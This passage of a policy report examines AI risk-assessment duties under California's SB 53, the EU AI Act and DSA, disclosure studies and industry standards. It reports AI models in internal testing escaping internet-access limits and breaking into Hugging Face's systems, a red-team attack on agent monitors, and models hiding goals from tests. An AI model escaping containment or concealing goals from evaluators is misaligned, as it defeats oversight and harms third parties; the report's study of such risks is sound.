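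A federal law could either extend the states' duties or abolish them, and SB 53 allows for both. California can let companies meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, and the state law does not apply where federal law overrides it. Even a Congress that wants strong rules might weaken the current ones if it has to override state law to reach a compromise.

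### Enforcement so far

The EU duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and restrict access to the EU market, wherever the developer has its headquarters. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and that refusing an information request is itself an offence.

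The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures, which are equal for a company with €500 million in turnover. For a company with €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, over a thousand times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also impose the fine before anyone is hurt, which avoids part of the judgment-proof problem. Liability for a catastrophe may exceed everything a company owns, but nearly any large developer could pay a fine for skipping a risk assessment, so the fine gives it a reason to do one.

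The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on others' models.

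In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament urge the EU to follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. This suggests that the Commission had so far done little more than ask questions. The signatories also warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results.

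The unit responsible for evaluating models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic moved almost three times as many technical employees to alignment and related work in November alone. A team of 36 could examine a few models closely but could hardly repeat every developer's tests.

California's enforcement is harder to judge, because incident reports to the state are exempt from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised yearly summaries starting in January 2027.

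### The companies these laws leave out

The table shows who has duties concerning systemic or catastrophic risk under these laws. It describes the New York and Illinois laws as they will apply once all their duties have taken effect.

| Company | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Yes | Yes, all duties |
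| Developer with a model above 10²⁶ operations and lower revenue | Yes, though small firms may comply in simpler ways | Basic information on each model, and incident reports |
| Developer whose largest model took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations | Yes, by presumption | No |
| Developer whose largest model took between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations | Only if the Commission designates the model | No |
| Company that adapts another firm's model | Only in exceptional cases | Not unless its own training reaches the threshold |
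| Bank that licenses a model for its chatbot | No | No |
| Bank that uses AI to score loan applicants | No, but high-risk rules will apply | No |

The bank that bought its chatbot would not have these duties even if it trained the model further on its own documents. Training a 400-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/400,000 of California's threshold.

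The AI Act regulates some uses of AI by ordinary companies. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as credit scoring, software that sorts job applications, and safety components in critical infrastructure. The rules for them cover the dangers of each system in its particular use. A bank that scores loan applicants with AI would have to assess the effect on their fundamental rights, which should make it look for unfair rejections. But it would not have to consider what happens if twenty banks reject the same applicants because they all license the same model.

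Even these narrower duties do not apply yet. The EU planned to apply most of the high-risk rules from August 2026, but deferred them to December 2027 or later in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The duty to assess effects on fundamental rights now starts on 2 December 2027. The Commission is still consulting on the template companies will have to use for this assessment, and Uuk reports that comments are open until 15 January 2027.

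### Should the duties reach further?

A narrow law puts the duty on the developers, who can do most to reduce the danger, and spares their customers from repeating the same tests. A small group of companies is also easier to supervise. The EU's evaluation team of 36 people could not read reports on loss of control from 10,000 banks and retailers, and most of those reports would probably be much the same.

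A computation threshold is also practical because a developer can estimate before a training run how much computation it will use, and so knows early whether the law will apply. A test based on how dangerous a model is would be closer to what lawmakers care about, but a company might learn whether the law applied only after building the model.

Lawmakers who know little also have reason to start small. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says that lawmakers can entrench bad rules by acting too early and leave society exposed by acting too late. In its view, SB 53 addresses this by requiring the companies with the most expertise to produce evidence that governments can check and use for later laws. But the report treats which companies to cover as a question California still has to work out.

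The main weakness of this approach is that computation and revenue are poor measures of danger. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, a dangerous capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, below both the US and EU thresholds. California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

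The EU can respond faster because the Commission can change its threshold without a new law. Recital 111 of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for adjustment. But the Act aims to cover models that match the most advanced ones. This favours raising the threshold as those models improve, even while cheaper training makes the dangerous capabilities of older models available to more companies. Hacker and colleagues' objection to the legal definition also applies here, since a capability is no less dangerous because newer models share it.

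California's revenue test exempts smaller frontier developers from SB 53's penalties and most of its duties, yet Shavell's model and the case of the Texas drillers both suggest that firms with few assets need the most outside pressure to prevent a disaster. Very few companies with less than $500 million in revenue can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, but a start-up with wealthy investors could, and falling costs will make this easier.

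None of this justifies making every deployer study systemic risk, since most cannot test a model for dangerous capabilities. A law could instead require deployers to report which important services rely on which model and what they would do if the model failed. The bank with the chatbot would fill in a short form each year, mostly with information that should already be in its contingency plan.

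## Do legal duties to assess wide harms change what firms do?

A legal duty to assess risk can lead a company to produce documents, improve its internal process, or change its conduct. The bank would have the documents once it sent in that form, but this would not by itself make it any safer. Its process would improve if someone took charge of the list of models and checked it before every new purchase. Its conduct would change if it trained enough call-centre staff to serve customers without the chatbot. Customers benefit mainly from changed conduct, which is also the hardest effect for outsiders to observe.

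The AI laws are too recent to have much of a record. There is more evidence on two older rules, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and a British rule that made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions.

### What the platforms wrote

Since 2023, the Digital Services Act (DSA) has required online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. In *Digital Services Act*, Peers (2026) lists the harms they must consider: illegal content; damage to human rights, public debate, elections and public security; and harm to health, children and victims of gender-based violence. These companies must also have an independent auditor check their compliance each year. The DSA is the closest precedent for the AI laws because it makes companies study harm to society and covers some of the same companies,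 such as Google.

Nineteen services published their first legally required assessments and audits in late 2024, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. The documents ran to thousands of pages, and Lawfare reports that people outside expert circles largely ignored them.

Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, examined the first two rounds of reports from social media companies. The companies kept mostly to the areas of risk that the law names, although that list is only a minimum. Meta was an exception and added a category for deceptive and misleading behaviour, such as fraud. Few companies defined systemic risk. X presented many of the harms on its service as extensions of risks that begin offline, and warned that bad actors "may stay a step ahead". In their filings to US investors, the large technology companies also tended to attribute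 societal harm to others.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that most of the first assessments and audits gave too little attention to how a platform's design contributes to risk, and were vague about their data, metrics and methods. The omission of design is serious because platforms decide which posts their software recommends, even though they can't control what scammers or extremists want to post.

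The ratings are also hard to compare. Watolla gives these examples from the 2024 reports:

| Service | Risk | Rating before safeguards | Rating after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | Illegal content | Medium | Low |
| Facebook | Child sexual abuse material | Tier 5 | Tier 2 |
| Facebook | Hate speech | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
| Instagram | Child sexual abuse material | Tier 4 | Tier 2 |
| Instagram | Infringement of intellectual property | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |

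Pinterest used four levels to rate severity, Snapchat used three, Meta used five, and Google used no scale. A reader cannot tell from these ratings whether illegal content is a bigger problem on Pinterest or on Facebook. Each company also judged how well its own safeguards worked, and in every row of the table it concluded that they had lowered the risk. The law permits this variety because, as *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) points out, it does not specify how to carry out the assessment or which indicators would credibly show a violation of people's rights.

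The newest reports are more specific in places. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025. Snapchat added the risks of children under 13 getting onto its service and of criminals recruiting children there. Google added the risks of people turning to AI when thinking about suicide and of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. The general duty to assess harm to children had applied for two years before the guidelines came out, so the detailed guidance probably did more to improve these passages than the general duty had.

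X's report shows that a company can cover a new risk while saying little about how its own products may contribute to it. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly discussed images that people make elsewhere and then post on X. At the time, the company was under investigation over the risk that its own chatbot, Grok, had generated such images.

### What regulators did with the reports

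The DSA also requires a board of national regulators to publish a yearly overview of the most prominent risks and the best ways to reduce them. Watolla criticises the first overview, from 2025, because it covers only risks that have already materialised, although the law also includes foreseeable ones, and because the board declined to judge whether any platform had complied. A regulator that took the same approach to catastrophic AI risk would not report on it until after a catastrophe.

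The European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, has been much tougher. Its first three fines were €120 million for X in December 2025, €200 million for Temu in May 2026 and €550 million for AliExpress in July, as Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*.

According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the online marketplace Temu filed a risk assessment that relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. The assessment seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods. The Commission knew this because it had hired an independent organisation to buy and test products from the site. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys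 contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that a child could choke on. Temu then had three months to submit a plan to correct the assessment.

The clearest change in internal process came from AliExpress, which agreed to legally binding commitments in 2025 (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*). The company promised a dedicated team to monitor whether its measures worked, and regular reports to an independent trustee, who would report to the Commission. The later fine does not show that this new process failed, because the Commission announced its preliminary findings on the breach at the same time as the commitments.

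AliExpress had 193 million European users, so the fine came to about €2.85 per user. If proper checks would have cost more than that per user, the company saved money by neglecting them, though further fines could erase the saving. AliExpress called the penalty disproportionate and said it invests substantial resources in managing risk.

Meta's case gives the most reason to doubt that naming a risk will lead a company to reduce it. Meta had added deception to its assessments on its own initiative. On 3 December 2026, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta's reports had identified the risk, which stayed largely unchanged over four years, but the company had not put adequate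 measures in place to detect fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk. Meta can still contest this finding. Its incentive to act is weakened because the advertisers pay the platform and users bear the losses.

An independent auditor may not be able to change a company's conduct either. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that checks would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

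Some conduct seems to have changed. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. But it was unclear how many AI-generated videos went unlabelled, so the figure doesn't show how often users are still deceived. In November 2026, the Commission told TikTok to change its recommendation feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). This finding is also preliminary.

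Even clear improvements would be hard to credit to the DSA, because parents, journalists and governments outside Europe were pressing platforms to protect children over the same years. To isolate the effect of a law, researchers need to compare the companies it covers with similar companies it does not cover.

### The British emissions rule

From late 2013, the UK required companies incorporated there and listed on a major stock exchange to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, but not to reduce them. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with about 100 listed companies elsewhere in the EU from 2009 to 2018.

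Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Suppose the other European companies' emissions fell from 100 to 90 after 2013, because of cleaner technology or a weak economy, while the British companies' emissions fell from 100 to 82.8. The method assumes that British emissions would also have fallen to 90 without the rule, so it attributes only the further fall from 90 to 82.8, a reduction of 8%, to the rule.

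Those figures are invented, but Downar and colleagues did find that emissions fell by about 8%. Emissions fell by about 13% relative to the cost of goods sold, so the companies were not simply producing less. Their gross profit margins did not change significantly. The emissions data came from the EU carbon market's register, and outside verifiers check each plant's emissions, so the result does not depend on what companies chose to write in their annual reports.

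The rule's effect is surprising because the register was already public. Anyone could have added up the emissions from a company's plants, and more than two-thirds of the British companies had also taken part in a voluntary reporting scheme. The rule put a single total in a document that investors and journalists read. Downar and colleagues call this a "pillory" effect. Their study is good evidence that compulsory reporting alone can change conduct, although 24 companies is a small group and the same law introduced other environmental reporting that may have contributed.

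The companies may have shifted some of their emissions to suppliers. The rule covered emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it bought, but not from its suppliers. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* (Deng, Hung and Wang, 2024) studied 321 British companies and 522 others. The emissions that the British companies had to report fell, but their suppliers' estimated emissions rose by 4.3%, leaving the total almost unchanged. Because estimates for suppliers are rough, the study also looked at suppliers' direct emissions. These rose at the British companies' foreign suppliers and fell at their British suppliers, which also had to report.

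In *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions*, Tan, Luo and Su (2026) studied rules in 45 countries and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Companies' emissions relative to their size fell by 7.5%, and their suppliers' emissions fell as well. Across the studies, companies improve the number they have to report, but the findings differ on whether the climate benefits as much as the reported improvement would imply.

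### Can AI risk be reported like carbon?

Saeri and colleagues cite the 8% result as an example of what compulsory disclosure can achieve, and argue that companies should report on a standard set of AI risks. The comparison is encouraging, but emissions are unusually easy to report. A company can work out much of its total from fuel bills, outsiders can check the calculation, and a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same whichever company emits it.

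Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe in this way. Suppose ten developers each have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe every year, and a reporting law leads all of them to halve it. Over 20 years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 90%, with the law and 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, without it. A study like Downar's could not detect the law's effect, because the most likely outcome in both cases is that no catastrophe happens.

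Tan and colleagues found that reporting rules worked better when they had a clear scope and focused on emissions than when they covered broad environmental and social topics. This suggests that a general duty to describe AI risks would achieve less than the British rule did. But reporting can also help with harms that are less uniform than carbon. Downar and colleagues cite a study which found that US mines became safer after mining companies had to include accidents and safety citations in their annual reports, even though a regulator had already published the same information. Another study they cite found that Chinese cities had less water and air pollution after local companies had to publish broad reports on social responsibility.

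AI companies could report things that outsiders can count, such as the share of AI agents' actions that a monitoring system checks, the number of times agents exceeded their permissions, and the days it took to fix a known weakness. None of these measures the risk of a catastrophe, but a developer would not want the worst figures in the industry. Emissions rose at the British companies' foreign suppliers, and AI reporting could have a similar problem. A developer could improve its figures by having a contractor run its riskiest experiments, just as a manufacturer could lower its reported emissions by buying the parts that take the most energy to make.

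### The AI laws so far

The leading AI developers had already published safety frameworks, so laws that require frameworks give them fewer new documents to write than the DSA gave the platforms. One real change concerns outside testing. In their own policies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The EU's code of practice requires more, because signatories must ensure that qualified, independent evaluators take part in testing their models.

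Outsiders can see little of how the laws have affected companies' internal processes, partly because California keeps incident reports confidential.

Public evidence on whether these duties change what firms do is mixed at best. California's law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but the law did not forbid the change. OpenAI was subject to both the EU and Californian duties in the summer of 2026, when an investigation began into a break-in by its models. During internal testing, the models had got around limits on internet access and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues blame this and similar incidents on weak monitoring and containment inside the developers. Having a framework had not fixed those weaknesses. But one break-in is not evidence that the laws had no effect, because there might have been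 more without them.

OpenAI will soon have to assess systemic risk under the DSA as well. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* puts the compliance deadline in January 2027. OpenAI will also have to consider harms that older chatbots could cause, which the DSA covers but the AI Act does not.

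### When the company supplies the evidence

A developer's claim that its model has no hidden goals is harder for the Commission to check than Temu's assessment, which it could check by buying a charger. The law mostly relies on the developer to produce the evidence for such a claim.

Better tests would solve only part of this problem. Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) that tests of a model's behaviour cannot prove that it lacks a dangerous property. A model that hides the property during testing produces the same test results as one that never had it.

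Suppose evaluators start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that a model without one always passes their test. If the test would expose a hidden goal half the time, a pass lowers the chance to

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 5.3%.

If the model can recognise every test and behave well during it, the chance stays at 10% no matter how many tests it passes. This problem affects outside evaluators as much as the developer's own staff. However, Seth and Sankarapu accept that ordinary tests are often good enough for measuring bias or for showing that a model has a particular capability.

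Seth and Sankarapu also want evaluators to examine the model's internal workings. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier that looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Even that rate of false alarms would make probes awkward to use on a large scale. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe checking a million answers would catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones. Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to be conclusive on their own, and independent evaluators rarely get the access they would need to use them.

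*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, says the state still needs to strengthen the organisations and methods for evaluating AI and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

### Assessors inside the company

Many of a developer's risks depend on facts that outside tests of a model can't reveal, such as whether anyone reads the alerts when an AI agent misbehaves. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

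Charnock and colleagues describe two cases in which developers gave outsiders this kind of access. In March 2026, one person from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. This is direct evidence that an outsider with good access can find things a company's own process misses. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face break-in and spent six days at OpenAI. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

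Charnock and colleagues make detailed recommendations for the next stage:

- Evaluators should be there continuously and should examine the monitoring of AI agents, the limits on what agents can do, and the alignment of the models.
- They should publish a detailed report at least every three months.
- The company could remove sensitive information from a report but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would say if a removal affected their conclusions.
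- A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and serious problems that remained unsolved would go to the board.

Embedded evaluators may see trade secrets, and staff have to spend time helping them. A company may also fear that a critical report would damage its reputation or weaken its position in court. Evaluators who depend on the company's invitation may hesitate to criticise it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded evaluators, but as long as this is voluntary, either company could withdraw the promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have their compliance with its law independently audited every year.

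A critical report also has to reach someone who can act on it. Pornhub's auditor could not make the company check its visitors' ages, and an embedded evaluator could not stop a training run. Charnock and colleagues propose that, as embedded evaluation matures, evaluators should take the most serious unresolved problems to a government body if the company's board does not deal with them.

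## What do industry standards ask firms to look at?

Lumenova predicted that most firms would look only at their own AI risks unless regulations or industry standards required more. A standard is a document in which a committee of experts sets out an agreed way of doing something. Companies can usually choose whether to follow one, but a standard can apply to firms that the AI laws don't cover, such as the bank that bought its chatbot from a supplier. How much a standard makes the bank look beyond its own risks depends on whose losses the bank has to count.

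### The organisation's own objectives

ISO 31000, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. In the introduction to the 2009 edition, ISO specified that it meant "an organization's objectives". ISO (2018) wrote the current edition for people who "create and protect value in organizations".

The notes to the definition, which the EU's railway agency (ERA) reproduces in *Risk*, allow objectives of different kinds and at different levels. A bank could therefore adopt the objective of not contributing to a financial panic, and the rest of the process would apply to that objective as it does to profit. But ISO 31000 does not require the bank to adopt such an objective.

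How the bank handles the chatbot's wrong answers depends on this choice. If its objective is to protect its profit, it counts only the refunds it pays and accepts the risk. If its objective is to keep customers from losing money through its mistakes, it counts all their losses and has to act. The bank would be following ISO 31000 correctly in both cases.

### A certificate for the chatbot

ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2023, removes part of that choice. It sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation runs its AI, and outside auditors can certify companies that meet them. To meet the standard, a company must assess its risks and also how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies.

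To get a certificate that covers its chatbot, the bank has to document the chatbot's intended use and the bank's own role, according to Hyperproof, which sells compliance software. ISMS.online, another vendor, lists what the impact assessment should record, including foreseeable misuse, good and bad effects, measures against failures, and the demographic groups affected. The standard also comes with 38 reference controls. The bank doesn't have to adopt them all, but Saeri and colleagues note that it must list every control and justify each inclusion or exclusion in writing. The bank then repeats internal audits and management reviews at set intervals.

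The bank's impact assessment should record the $75,000 that customers lose without compensation. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on such losses, so the bank could record them, point out that it refunds anyone who complains, and leave the chatbot as it is. The certificate would show that the bank has a working process for managing its AI, but not that the chatbot is safe.

| Harm | What the certified bank has to do | What it may leave out |
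|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about charges | Assess the effect on customers, whether or not they complain | Refunds for those who never complain |
| The same false answer from many banks' chatbots | Consider how its own chatbot could affect society | How many other banks use the model |
| A day-long outage at the supplier | Consider how the failure would affect its customers | The effect of many banks failing over to call centres at once |
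| A stranger's misuse of the same model | Consider foreseeable misuse of the chatbot | Misuse of the model anywhere else |

The bank has the most freedom where many firms cause harm together. In the earlier example of 20 firms using one model, no firm could lower the expected public loss of $25 million a year by switching back alone. Each firm could therefore truthfully write that its own use of the model adds nothing to the danger, and the 20 assessments together would account for none of the expected loss.

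The firms could instead divide the loss equally and record $1.25 million each. ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes neither method, and the first gives a firm less reason for concern. ISO's later and more detailed guidance on impact assessments, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers effects on "individuals, groups, or society at large", but it is also meant for organisations examining their own AI systems. They would need other firms' data to see the combined risk.

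### Harm to connected systems

The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US standards agency NIST, comes closer to naming systemic risk. It distinguishes harm to people, to organisations and to ecosystems. An ecosystem here can be any set of things that depend on one another, and NIST's examples include the global financial system, supply chains and the natural environment. A risk manager using this list could record a run on several banks as harm to an ecosystem.

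NIST's framework is voluntary, and each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate. Saeri and colleagues count 72 subcategories of practice in it, grouped under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company could work through all of them and still conclude that harm to the financial system is not its responsibility.

Other groups can write extensions, called profiles, that adapt the framework to a technology or sector. In 2026, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published an updated profile for general-purpose AI and a first one for AI agents. These profiles fill a gap in the framework, which has to suit every kind of AI, including products such as spam filters that a buyer has no reason to test for dangerous capabilities.

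*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) proposed adding catastrophic and systemic risks to NIST's framework before NIST had finished it. An organisation would report whether its AI system could be part of correlated failures across critical infrastructure or essential services. It would also report risks that accumulate or compound across society, while taking care not to give attackers useful details. The bank could only partly answer the first point. It knows its payments service relies on the model, but only the supplier or a regulator could tell it how many other banks' services do.

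### Europe writes its own standards

The European Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system required by the AI Act's high-risk rules. It therefore asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a new quality management standard, along with others on subjects such as risk management and human oversight.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach to ISO 31000. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and is expressly "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It borrows from product safety and, like the AI Act, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Under this definition, an injury counts in full even if nobody sues, but a fine or a lost customer does not count.

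The draft changes whose losses matter, but a provider still examines one AI system at a time. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts only if it can affect people's health, safety or rights. The provider of a hospital's AI system would have to consider a power cut that endangered patients. A financial crash that wiped out savings but violated nobody's rights would probably fall outside the assessment.

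Providers must also set objective criteria for how much risk is acceptable, but the draft doesn't specify any levels, so they can choose their own. Developers have the same freedom under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Some freedom is hard to avoid in a standard that has to cover both exam-marking software and medical devices.

The European standards are late. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, the first deadline was April 2025 and the second August 2026. To speed up the work, the standards bodies decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation went well, and to deal with any comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. As a result, a company may have to work with a first version that still has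 known faults.

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the quality management standard, EN 18286, has been applicable since 14 October 2026. The draft risk standard went out for consultation in May, and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists it as still in development. Companies have some time to prepare because the EU has deferred most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later.

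### The Hiroshima reports

Under another voluntary scheme, companies report publicly on how they manage risk. The Group of Seven (G7) industrial countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and adopted a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a form for companies to report how they follow the code, and published the first reports that spring.

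Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* that 24 organisations had reported by late November 2025, although the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* puts the first round at 25. The form had 39 mostly open-ended questions, including one on how the organisation defined or classified AI risks "such as unreasonable risks". The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages.

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. They found most answers too general to verify. Companies described red teams and safety tests but rarely gave results such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Thirteen organisations wrote about company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. As a result, readers often could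 not compare two companies.

In the reports, telecoms operators and IT services companies tended to handle AI within their existing risk management and engaged little with dangers specific to frontier models. *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (MLex, 2025) reports that the OECD's analysis found larger developers had more advanced ways to assess systemic and society-wide risks, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks. This fits Lumenova's view that resources matter. But the larger developers also build the most powerful models and face the most scrutiny, so their size may not be the reason.

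The OECD launched version 2.0 of the form on 28 May 2026. It has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, and replaces open-ended questions with structured ones. Saeri and colleagues report that it includes explicit questions about systemic risks, with indicative thresholds, and about AI agents. The OECD also invites organisations to describe situations in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk.

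These questions should make it harder to overlook systemic risk, especially for a deployer that has never considered it. But version 2.0 does not ask a company to list the risks it faces or to match its safeguards to them. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company could describe its whole risk-management process without naming a single AI risk. For example, a bank could say that it reviews its suppliers every year without saying whether it has considered the risk of all its competitors using the same supplier.

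According to OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new form by its launch, including Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google took part in the first round but were not on that list, though the OECD accepts reports at any time.

The OECD checks that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but it does not assess whether the answers are true. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* allows it to remove an organisation from its public list for giving inaccurate information or acting against its own report. The OECD would have to learn of either problem from someone else, such as a journalist, a regulator or a whistleblower.

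### A test in the chemical industry

Chemical companies in the United States tried a similar approach decades earlier. In 1984, a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, and damaged trust in the whole industry. The main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on issues such as pollution and safety that its members had to adopt. In the 1990s the programme had no outside certification and no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

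*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined the results by comparing members with other chemical companies, using the toxic releases that American plants had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. Larger plants normally release more, so King and Lenox estimated the typical release for a plant's size and line of business and measured how far each plant was above or below it. For example, if similar plants usually release 10 tonnes a year, a plant that releases 12 is 20% above the norm.

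Companies with worse pollution records were more likely to belong to the programme, and members then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox attribute this to opportunism. A company with a poor record gains the most from being associated with cleaner companies, and if nobody enforces the codes, it can get that benefit without paying for improvements.

The study does not prove that Responsible Care made anyone pollute more. Members chose to belong to the association, and some may have had older plants that were harder to clean up. Toxic releases are also a poor measure of the risk of another Bhopal, which the programme was meant to reduce too. But it would be surprising for members to fall behind if the codes had greatly improved their conduct.

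The British emissions rule, by contrast, did lead companies to cut their emissions. Plant-level figures were public in both cases, so publicity alone does not explain the difference. British companies had to show investors a single emissions total, whereas a Responsible Care member could point to its membership instead.

The Hiroshima scheme has the same weakness, because it puts vague reports on the same public list as detailed ones. According to Bogen and colleagues, participants in an earlier study objected to a proposal to score or rank the reports. Scores would have discouraged companies from submitting vague reports, though they might also have put some companies off reporting at all.

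ISO/IEC 42001 is less prone to this problem because an auditor can refuse a certificate. But auditors check the company's management system, which can be well run and still leave out systemic risk. An industry body can also enforce high standards on its members, as the US nuclear industry's peer-review organisation has done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who argue that outside audits and verification could make up for some weaknesses of self-governance in AI.

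### How voluntary standards gain force

Under European law, once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a "presumption of conformity". If a regulator disagrees, it has to prove its case. The company may use another method, but then it must show that the method is good enough.

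*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) explains that the EU has long used such standards for product safety, together with the CE mark found on toys and appliances. Standards for AI involve more judgement. For example, the Act requires "effective" human oversight, and Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that a provider will rely on its risk management system to decide what that means for its product. The people who write the risk standard therefore have a large say in what the law requires. If they leave out correlated failure, a company can follow the standard and be presumed to comply without ever considering it.

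Courts can give standards force too. In a negligence case, a judge may treat compliance with a recognised standard as evidence of reasonable care, so the bank's certificate could help it defend a claim over the chatbot. But following common practice is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable after barges they were towing sank in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Radios were not yet standard equipment on tugs, but the court held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

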